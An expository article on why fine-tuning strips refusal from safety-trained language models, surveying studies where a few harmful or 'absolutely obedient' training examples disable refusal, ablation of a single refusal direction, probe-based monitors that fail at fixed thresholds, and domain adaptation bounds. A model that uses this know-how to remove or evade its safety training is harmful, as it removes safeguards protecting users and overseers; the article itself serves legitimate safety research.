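# Domain adaptation bounds and the loss of refusal after fine-tuning

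## Refusal, fine-tuning and hidden states

A safety-trained language model answers most requests but refuses some, such as a request for instructions on building a bomb. Companies and private users often train such a model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning, and this can make the model stop refusing. Sometimes an attacker intends this, but it can also happen to someone who only wanted a better customer-service assistant.

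One proposed explanation for the loss of refusal is that fine-tuning makes the model represent harmful prompts (those a safety-trained model should refuse) and benign prompts (those it should answer) so similarly that its later stages cannot distinguish them. Domain adaptation theory studies classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and then used on another. It bounds a classifier's error partly by a distance between the two kinds, so it seems suited to predicting when refusal will fail. Few papers have applied it to this question.

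### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a chat model to predict text from a very large corpus, then use post-training to shape how it answers. Refusal comes mostly from post-training. In a supervised stage, developers show the model prompts together with the replies they want, and for a harmful prompt the wanted reply is a refusal. A later stage often trains the model on comparisons between replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training item holds two replies to one prompt, and training makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, builds these pairs by having the model answer each harmful prompt three times. If the answers include both a natural refusal and an unsafe completion, the refusal becomes the chosen reply and the unsafe completion becomes the rejected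 one.

Refusal data can be a small part of post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the post-training mix of Olmo 3, an openly documented model. The mix has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of its safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the supervised examples, about half a percent.

OpenAI's reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which a reward scores the model's own sampled replies. Until 2025 the company rewarded correct refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the change OpenAI made for GPT-5. The reward became the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply gets no reward and a safe partial answer can get a high one. Yuan and colleagues had found refusal training brittle. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question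 about igniting a pyrotechnic charge, but refused a request for the same information that was worded more maliciously. The labels "harmful" and "benign" therefore don't separate prompts cleanly.

The refusal gap is a useful summary of the behaviour. It is the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 3% of benign ones has a gap of 0.95. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both have a gap of zero. Most studies report something narrower, such as the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe reply. That share cannot be found by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because a reply can be safe without containing a refusal phrase. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an explicit-refusal classifier with an automatic safety rater on 91,090 replies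 to harmful prompts. The two disagreed on more than a tenth of the replies, mostly on safe ones with no refusal phrase.

### What fine-tuning changes, and what it breaks

Supervised fine-tuning starts from the finished model and adjusts its weights to make a new set of replies more probable. With prompts *u*ᵢ, wanted replies *a*ᵢ and original weights θ, it looks for the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ).

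The fine-tuning objective sums only over the new examples. If none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests it refused before.

Full fine-tuning may alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank addition to some of them. A weight matrix *W*₀ becomes *W*₀ + *BA*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 16, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to 131,072. *B* starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the original. LoRA limits the rank of the update but does not by itself keep the update small.

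The finding that fine-tuning erodes refusal dates from October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful prompts with harmful answers, for under 20 cents. They then gave it 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. On Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the same ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty examples raised it to 80.3%.

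Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even without harmful data. Qi and colleagues wrote ten more examples, with no toxic content, that taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient agent. These did about as much damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo as the harmful examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, also weakened refusal, though less. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of responses given the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

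Fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken refusal in newer models too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a loss they describe as mild but which suggests a rather rough training run. With LoRA, the unsafe share was 2.4% after 100 examples and reached 44.8% only after 5,000. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also used LoRA on this model with 100 ordinary Alpaca examples and found no loss of safety. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.01 before and 1.00 after. Whether ordinary data erode refusal therefore depends heavily on the training method and the amount of data. Harmful data erode it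 more reliably. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 100 harmful examples for six models from four families, and refusal of harmful prompts fell close to zero in all six.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

These results describe models' outputs, but the proposed explanation concerns their internal computation. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds a contribution from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then one from a small feed-forward network. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 coordinates. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of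 its reply.

Unless stated otherwise, "hidden state" means the hidden state of the prompt's last token. The readout is the part of the model that turns hidden states into refusal or compliance, and it includes every layer after the measured one.

What a hidden state encodes depends on the token it is read from. Chat models wrap each request in a template, so the prompt's last token is usually a formatting marker that follows the user's last word. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models hold harmfulness and refusal in different directions, and a summary post for the paper locates them at different tokens. At the user's last word, hidden states cluster by whether the request is harmful. At the prompt's last token, they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse or comply, so a harmful request that the model will accept sits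 among the accepted benign ones. A researcher who looks only at the last token could mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of the distinction between harmful and benign requests.

The best-known result about refusal inside models comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each layer and template token, they took the difference between the average hidden states of 128 harmful prompts and 128 benign ones, then kept the most effective of these candidate directions. Deleting that direction from the hidden states at every layer and token made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse benign ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga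 can be dangerous.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found cones of directions that can each control refusal, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found the directions geometrically distinct, though steering along any of them had much the same effect.

The 2024 experiment is only suggestive on the question of merging. It shows that a change in very few dimensions can switch refusal off. But the deleted direction was the difference between the two averages, so deleting it at the layer and token where it was measured makes those averages coincide. Because the intervention disrupts both refusal and the separation of the prompts, the experiment doesn't establish which loss mattered.

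### Probes, rankings and thresholds

To find out whether hidden states still distinguish harmful from benign prompts, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from a hidden state. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way to see what each layer of a network makes available. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a single score. With thousands of coordinates, it can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred training prompts, so only its performance on prompts outside the training set counts as evidence. Good performance on those prompts shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not whether the readout uses it.

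A researcher can probe a fine-tuned model in two ways. Training a new probe on the model tests whether any linear rule still works. Applying a frozen probe, one trained on the original model and left unchanged, tests whether the old rule still works, and it may fail even when a new probe succeeds.

The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, and, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) notes, it does not depend on how common each class is. A working monitor also needs a fixed threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a frozen probe scores ten prompts before and after fine-tuning, with its threshold at 0.

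| Prompt | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Harmful 2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Harmful 3 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Harmful 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Harmful 5 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Benign 1 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Benign 2 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Benign 3 | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Benign 4 | −2.0 | −2.8 |
| Benign 5 | −2.6 | −3.3 |

Five harmful and five benign prompts make 25 pairs. Before fine-tuning, the harmful prompt has the higher score in every pair, and the threshold sorts all ten prompts correctly. After fine-tuning, every score is lower, but the lowest harmful score (−0.9) is still above the highest benign one (−1.4), so all 25 pairs remain in order and AUROC is still 1. But only two of the five harmful prompts now score above the original threshold. Moving the threshold to −1.1 would sort all ten prompts correctly again, but this requires knowing where to move it.

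AUROC falls only when a harmful prompt's score drops below a benign prompt's. If the fifth harmful prompt had dropped to −2.0, it would have ranked below two benign prompts, leaving 23 of 25 pairs in order and an AUROC of 0.92. Lee and colleagues found the sliding pattern in real models after harmful fine-tuning, where frozen probes often still ranked prompts well even though their old thresholds failed. AUROC and the detection rate at a chosen threshold can even move in opposite directions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an exploratory test of monitors for AI agents in which, after a change to a monitor's training objective, AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918 while the share of true cases caught at a nominal 10% false-alarm limit rose from 78% to 81%.

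### Three events

Discussions of fine-tuning often confuse three effects it can have on a model. First, the model's hidden states can drift, meaning that the same prompt produces a different vector than before. Second, the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts can merge, so that no rule of the chosen class, such as linear rules, separates them. Third, the model can stop refusing harmful prompts.

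Hidden states can drift without the two groups merging. Adding the same vector to the hidden state of every prompt can produce arbitrarily large drift while leaving the distance between the groups unchanged. Refusal can also be lost without merging. The readout may behave somewhat like the frozen threshold in the table, in that it was trained to refuse when hidden states lay in a certain region, and they have since moved out of it together. Fine-tuning can also alter the readout itself. If fine-tuning changes only layers above the measured one, refusal may disappear even though the measured hidden states do not move.

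Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on benign data and compared its hidden states on harmful prompts with those of the original model. The states had shifted markedly along a direction associated with compliance but only slightly along one associated with harmfulness. The fine-tuned model answered many more harmful requests, even though its hidden states for harmful and benign prompts remained visibly separate. The evidence for this separation is two-dimensional plots, which can show that groups are separate but don't give an error rate. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that deliberately training models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness.

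Where fine-tuning does merge the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts, merging would still be the simplest cause of lost refusal, because the readout cannot act on a difference that is missing from everything it reads. It is not yet known whether a measurable distance links merging, drift and the loss of refusal closely enough to predict that loss. The distance between harmful and benign prompts inside the fine-tuned model is relevant to merging, while drift concerns the distance between the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts. Neither distance measures refusal. Domain adaptation theory offers the H-divergence as a candidate for both distances. It measures how differently the rules in a chosen class respond to two distributions.

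## What domain adaptation theory proves

The H-divergence comes from research on applying classifiers to data that differs from their training data. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on email that its current users have labelled, then installs it for a new user whose email looks different and has no labels. The company can measure the filter's error rate on the old email, but it needs to know the error rate on the new email. Researchers call the labelled data the source and the unlabelled data the target. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues studied when a classifier trained on the source would work on the target. The group's fuller account, *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), contains the bound that most later work builds on.

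In this theory, a domain consists of a distribution over inputs and a labelling function that gives each input its correct label. The source and target can differ in either part. A rule *h* assigns each input a 0 or a 1. Its source error, εₛ(*h*), is the probability that it mislabels a random source input. Its target error, εₜ(*h*), is the same probability for a random target input. Measuring the target error requires target labels.

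### Two divergences

To compute the H-divergence, fix a class H of rules, such as all linear rules. For each rule, compare how often it outputs 1 on the source with how often it outputs 1 on the target. The H-divergence is twice the largest difference:

*d*(H) = 2 max |Prₛ[*h*(*x*) = 1] − Prₜ[*h*(*x*) = 1]|, over all *h* in H.

Computing this quantity requires no labels, but its value depends heavily on the class H. The divergence is zero for every pair of distributions if H contains only the two constant rules, but only for identical distributions if H contains every possible rule.

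The bound on target error uses a different class, because an error is a disagreement between the classifier and the correct labelling. For every pair of rules *h* and *h*′ in H, Ben-David and colleagues form a new rule that outputs 1 exactly where *h* and *h*′ disagree. These new rules make up the class HΔH, and the HΔH-divergence is

*d*(HΔH) = 2 max |Prₛ[*h* ≠ *h*′] − Prₜ[*h* ≠ *h*′]|, over all *h* and *h*′ in H.

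An invented example shows how the two divergences differ. Suppose inputs are numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the source and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the target. Suppose also that H contains the threshold rules, which output 1 for every input above some cutoff. A cutoff of 0.25 gives the largest difference between source and target, with 75% of source inputs and 100% of target inputs above it, so the H-divergence is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Two threshold rules disagree on the inputs between their cutoffs. Rules with cutoffs at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on 50% of source inputs and 100% of target inputs, so the HΔH-divergence is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

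### The bound and its proof

Let *g* be the rule in H with the lowest total error on the two domains. That total is the joint error term:

λ = εₛ(*g*) + εₜ(*g*).

Ben-David and colleagues proved that every rule *h* in H satisfies

εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + ½ *d*(HΔH) + λ.

When the divergence comes from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If *h* mislabels a target input, then either *g* mislabels it too or *h* and *g* disagree about it. Writing εₜ(*h*, *g*) for how often the two rules disagree on the target, this gives

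εₜ(*h*) ≤ εₜ(*g*) + εₜ(*h*, *g*).

By the definition of the HΔH-divergence, the rate of disagreement between two rules in H changes by at most half the divergence from one domain to the other:

εₜ(*h*, *g*) ≤ εₛ(*h*, *g*) + ½ *d*(HΔH).

On the source, *h* and *g* can disagree only where one of them is wrong:

εₛ(*h*, *g*) ≤ εₛ(*h*) + εₛ(*g*).

Substituting the last two lines into the first leaves the source error of *h*, half the divergence, and the two errors of *g*, which add up to λ.

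In the invented example, suppose the correct label is 1 above 0.5 in the source and 1 above 0.55 in the target, and a trained classifier has its cutoff at 0.4. It mislabels the source inputs between 0.4 and 0.5, so its source error is 0.10. The best joint cutoff is 0.55, which mislabels 5% of the source and none of the target, so λ is 0.05. The bound is therefore 0.10 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.65. The true target error is 0.30, the share of target inputs between 0.4 and 0.55.

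With other labels, the bound can be exact. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.75 in both domains and the classifier's cutoff is 0.25. The classifier mislabels half the source and all of the target. Since λ is 0, the bound is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1, which equals the target error. The H-divergence would instead give 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is below the target error, so the theorem needs the divergence built on pairs of rules.

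The theorem gives only an upper bound on target error, so a large divergence allows a high target error but does not imply one. For example, two domains may share no inputs, which can raise the divergence to its maximum of 2, and a classifier may still label both perfectly.

### Estimating the divergence

In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. They label every source input 0 and every target input 1, and train on equal numbers of each. If the best rule in H has an error rate of *e*, the H-divergence between the samples is 2(1 − 2*e*), provided that H also contains the opposite of each of its rules. An error rate of 0.5, which is guessing, gives a divergence of 0. An error rate of 0.2 gives 1.2, and a perfect classifier gives 2. This estimate is usually called the proxy A-distance.

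The proxy A-distance tends to be too low for use in the bound. Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is computationally intractable, so a trained classifier may miss it and understate the H-divergence. The H-divergence is also usually smaller than the HΔH-divergence, which the theorem uses. In the invented example, the best threshold rule for telling source from target is wrong 37.5% of the time, which gives a proxy A-distance of 0.5, but the correct value for the theorem is 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem requires an upper estimate and that their procedure gives a lower one. Putting a proxy A-distance into the formula therefore does not give a guaranteed limit on target error.

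Total variation, Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) are all based on the largest difference between a function's average values on two distributions. They differ in which functions they allow.

| Distance | Functions allowed | What a bound on target error must assume | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | Disagreements between two rules in H | The classifier belongs to H | The best pair of rules is hard to find |
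| Total variation | Every yes-or-no rule | Nothing about the classifier | Finite samples of arbitrary distributions give no accurate estimate |
| Wasserstein distance | Functions whose value changes no faster than the input moves | Errors vary gradually with the input | The result depends on how one measures distance between inputs |
| MMD | Functions of limited size built from a kernel, which is a chosen measure of similarity between inputs | Such functions can represent the classifier's errors | The result depends on the kernel |

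Wasserstein distance can be interpreted physically as the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other. Multiplying every coordinate by ten makes this distance ten times larger but doesn't change the H-divergence for linear rules, because a linear rule can tell the domains apart exactly as well as before.

Theorists have extended the original bound to these distances and to other kinds of task. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended it to arbitrary loss functions, so that it covers predicting numbers as well as classes. But changing the distance has generally not removed the bound's dependence on target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists dozens of bounds and marks those with a term that nobody can estimate from the available data, including all the listed bounds based on Wasserstein distance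 or MMD.

*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (Wang and Mao, 2024) gives a newer bound that compares the trained classifier with every other rule, instead of comparing all pairs of rules. This can make the divergence term smaller, but λ remains. Wang and Mao write that λ might be inevitable, and that it can be very pessimistic when the correct labels differ between domains.

### Why λ matters

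Source labels and unlabelled target data cannot determine λ, because λ includes the error of *g* on the target. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible. That was reasonable, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same whatever the product, but it was a judgement about the task that the unlabelled data could not have confirmed.

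If that judgement is wrong, a divergence of zero does not guarantee low target error. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) constructed a simple case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and are labelled 1 above −0.5 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and are labelled 1 below 1.5 and 0 otherwise. A rule that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere labels both domains perfectly, so λ is 0 for any class that contains this rule.

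Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between them is zero. But the correct label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and 1 below 0.5 in the target. A classifier that labels a point correctly in one domain labels the same point incorrectly in the other, so its source and target error rates always add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source mislabels the entire target.

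The bound still holds, because the transformation raised λ from 0 to 1. But a researcher who measured only the source error and the divergence would find zero for both and might expect success. The transformation did the damage by sending inputs with different labels to the same point. For instance, −0.3 has label 1 and 1.7 has label 0, but both move to 0.7. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues more generally that the classic bounds apply to a fixed representation and do not account for the information lost when a representation maps different inputs to the same point.

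Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved an upper bound that replaces λ with the rate at which the correct source and target labelling functions disagree, measured on whichever domain gives the lower rate. This term is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on the class H, but estimating it still requires target labels.

### Aligned domains with different label frequencies

These results matter for a popular family of adaptation methods, which train a network to represent both domains alike. Such training reduces the divergence by design. It can also force the network into errors if the two domains contain the labels in different proportions. Let *Y* be the correct label and *Z* the network's representation of the input, and write *J*(*Y*) and *J*(*Z*) for the Jensen-Shannon distances between source and target in each. If *J*(*Y*) is at least as large as *J*(*Z*), the lower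 bound proved by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues is

εₛ + εₜ ≥ ½ (*J*(*Y*) − *J*(*Z*))².

The scale of *J* affects the result. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. In this theorem the divergence runs from 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms its maximum would be about 0.69.

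Suppose that half of source inputs but only a tenth of target inputs have label 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the label distributions is then 0.147, and the distance, its square root, is 0.383. If the representations match perfectly, *J*(*Z*) is 0 and the two errors must add up to at least ½ × 0.147, or about 0.073.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues note that their bound is not necessarily the tightest, and a separate, direct derivation gives a much stronger limit here. When the representations match, any classifier that uses them outputs 1 with the same frequency, *p*, in both domains. The source error is at least the gap between *p* and 0.5, and the target error is at least the gap between *p* and 0.1, so together they are at least 0.4. If the match is imperfect, the same reasoning shows that the errors of any classifier in H add up to at least the difference in label frequencies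 minus half the H-divergence between the representations. Equal label frequencies do not guarantee success, however. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, half of each domain has label 1, so both limits are zero, yet the errors add up to 1.

They also trained an adaptation network on source-target pairs from three collections of handwritten or photographed digits that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In four such tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This fits the theorem, although another kind of overtraining could produce a similar curve.

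### Impossibility results

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm can avoid these failures in general by making fuller use of the unlabelled target data. They paid particular attention to covariate shift, a common assumption that each input has the same correct label in both domains and only the frequencies of inputs change.

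One of their examples alternates target and source points along a line, with every target point labeled 1 and every source point labeled 0. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains. Suppose there are 100 points in each domain and H contains the rules that output 1 below some cutoff. Any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, so the HΔH-divergence is 0.02. H contains a perfect rule for each domain alone, but no single cutoff has low error on both, and λ is 0.99. Any rule in H that makes no errors on the source mislabels at least 99% of the target.

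Every other algorithm fails on the same arrangement. Suppose the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. An algorithm that receives labelled source points and unlabelled target points gets identical data in both cases. Whatever classifier it produces, the target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however much data of this kind the algorithm receives.

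Ben-David, Luu and colleagues used constructions like this to prove that covariate shift with either a small divergence or a small λ alone does not guarantee success. In either case, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is some labelling of the target for which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more. By the upper bound, a small divergence and a small λ together do guarantee a target error close to the source error, even without covariate shift.

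Reweighting gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In one pair of examples, source inputs cover the range from 0 to 1 and target inputs cover only a small part at the top. Reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to nearly zero with one set of target labels, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% when those labels are flipped. The training data are the same in both examples, so an algorithm cannot determine from them whether reweighting will help.

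These are all worst-case results. They rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that adaptation usually fails, and real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next. Stronger assumptions can make guarantees possible, but Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under some very strong assumptions, the number of samples required grows without limit as the domain grows.

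### Does divergence predict accuracy in practice?

Ben-David and colleagues tested whether a divergence can be a useful predictor even when it guarantees nothing. They trained classifiers to judge whether Amazon reviews of products such as books and kitchenware were positive or negative, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Classifiers made more errors when their training domain had a larger proxy A-distance from clothing, so the proxy helped identify which domains would transfer badly. But it was useless as an estimate of the error rate. For books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound allowed an error rate worse than guessing.

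Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, ran a much larger test. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on one domain and tested it on others, in 130 scenarios covering three tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, and judging sentiment. They then correlated the loss of accuracy with 12 measures of distance. Six of these show the range of results:

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
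|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A-distance | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The proxy A-distance was the best of the 12 measures for parts of speech and fairly consistent across tasks. Kashyap and colleagues recommend it as a reliable indicator, but their figures support a weaker claim. If the reported correlations are ordinary linear ones, the proxy A-distance accounts for 18% to 29% of the variation in accuracy loss. A comparison of word frequencies, which does not use the model's representations, did better on two of the three tasks. Changing only the kernel moved MMD's correlation on names from 0.22 to 0.50. Kashyap and colleagues also assumed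 that the correct labels did not change between domains, and warned that differences in label frequencies might distort the results.

Some of the remaining variation comes from the difficulty of the target, since a classifier may lose accuracy on a new domain that is hard even for a classifier trained on it. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates this effect from that of divergence between domains. The difference in difficulty between domains strongly predicted how far accuracy fell below its level on the source. Divergence better predicted how far a transferred classifier fell short of one trained on the target. A monitor that raises an alarm when accuracy falls would need to account for both difficulty and divergence.

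Other tests give conflicting results on how well distances work. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found that MMD and Fréchet distance, another common measure, gave unreliable estimates of accuracy under various shifts, and that the change in a classifier's confidence between the two datasets gave better estimates. But *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a close match between estimated divergence and actual error. That study trained predictors of human-readable concepts on a network's internal activations, then used the 2(1 − 2*e*) formula to compare the activations on source and target data. Matched domains had divergences near zero, and the most unfamiliar domain had the highest divergences and errors. A contrast that large is easier to detect than differences among moderately unfamiliar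 domains.

*Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Gao, 2026) concludes that Kullback-Leibler divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distance all fail to explain how well models transfer between language tasks. But in the paper's published figures, the correlation with target error is about 0.96 for Wasserstein distance, compared with 0.59 for MMD and 0.38 for Kullback-Leibler divergence. The data cover only six pairs of tasks, which is too few to settle the question either way.

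A more basic difficulty is that distances between inputs respond to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that classify rows of a table. It introduces an alarm based on how easily a model can learn to contradict its own predictions on new data while remaining accurate on familiar data. Across 14 datasets, the alarm matched or outperformed existing detectors on harmful shifts and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the loss of accuracy rather than with the size of the shift.

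## What the bounds imply about refusal

When the theory is applied to refusal, an input is the hidden state that a model computes at one chosen layer for the prompt's last token. A rule maps that hidden state to 1 for refusal or 0 for compliance, and the model's readout is one such rule. The correct label is refusal for a harmful prompt and compliance for a benign one. This application of the theory and the three results below are original to this reference. They follow in a few lines from published definitions but are not published theorems about language models.

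Half the H-divergence between two distributions is the largest difference, over the rules in H, in how often a rule outputs 1 on each. It runs from 0 to 1, so one can compare it directly with a difference between refusal rates.

An invented example illustrates all three results. Suppose the readout computes a single score from each hidden state, and the model refuses when the score is above 2. In the original model, the scores are normally distributed with mean 0 for benign prompts and mean 4 for harmful ones, and with a standard deviation of 1 for both. H contains the rules that compare the score with some threshold. The model refuses 97.7% of harmful prompts and 2.3% of benign ones, so the refusal gap is 0.954. No other threshold gives a larger gap, so the half-divergence between harmful and benign prompts is also 0.954.

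Fine-tuning then lowers every score by 3 and leaves the threshold at 2. The benign mean is now −3 and the harmful mean is 1, so the model refuses only 15.9% of harmful prompts and practically no benign ones. But the two groups are as far apart as before, with a half-divergence of 0.954, and a probe that ranks prompts by this score still has an AUROC of 0.998.

### Two comparisons

A small divergence is good news in one comparison and bad news in another.

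| | Harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning | Benign and harmful prompts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hidden states of harmful prompts in the original model | Hidden states of benign prompts in the fine-tuned model |
| Target | Hidden states of the same prompts in the fine-tuned model | Hidden states of harmful prompts in the fine-tuned model |
| Correct response | Refuse in both | Comply on the source, refuse on the target |
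| Effect of a small divergence | An unchanged readout refuses about as often as before | No rule in H can refuse selectively |

Comparing the same harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning simplifies the theory. Every correct label is "refuse", so a rule makes an error exactly when it outputs 0. Ben-David and colleagues' bound therefore holds with the ordinary H-divergence in place of the HΔH-divergence. The joint error term, λ, is also zero if H contains the rule that always refuses.

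When the comparison is between benign and harmful prompts, a rule errs by refusing benign prompts and by accepting harmful ones. These two error rates add up to 1 minus the rule's refusal gap, and λ is the lowest possible total. If H contains the opposite of each of its rules, λ equals 1 minus half the divergence, so reducing the divergence raises λ by half as much. If H also contains the rule that never refuses, the two terms that the bound adds to the source error total at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

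Lower bounds on error are more useful in this comparison. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for domain adaptation applies in its most extreme form, because all of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones have the label "refuse". If the hidden states for both kinds of prompt have the same distribution, the theorem implies that the two error rates add up to at least 0.5. A direct calculation gives exactly 1, since any rule based on those states then refuses both kinds of prompt equally often.

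A researcher has to measure drift separately for harmful and benign prompts, because comparing the pooled prompts before and after fine-tuning can miss a complete failure. Suppose half the prompts are harmful, and fine-tuning swaps the two groups' score distributions, so that harmful prompts now have a mean score of 0 and benign prompts a mean of 4. The pooled distribution has not changed, so every divergence between before and after is zero, even though the model now refuses 98% of benign prompts and 2% of harmful ones.

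### Result 1: separation limits the refusal gap

If a rule in H that reads the measured hidden state determines refusal, then

refusal gap ≤ half-divergence between harmful and benign prompts.

The refusal gap is the difference in how often the readout outputs 1 on harmful and on benign prompts. The half-divergence is the largest such difference over all rules in H. The readout is one of those rules, so the refusal gap is at most the half-divergence.

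If the half-divergence after fine-tuning is 0.2, a model that refuses 2% of benign prompts can refuse at most 22% of harmful ones. To refuse 98% of harmful prompts, it would have to refuse at least 78% of benign ones. A model whose hidden states for harmful and benign prompts have merged therefore cannot refuse selectively, but it can still refuse everything.

Separation does not guarantee selective refusal. In the running example, the separation after fine-tuning would allow a refusal gap of 0.954, but the actual gap is 0.159 because the readout still uses a threshold of 2. A threshold of −1 would restore the original refusal rates. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models without safety training, which never learned to refuse, already distinguish harmful from benign prompts well.

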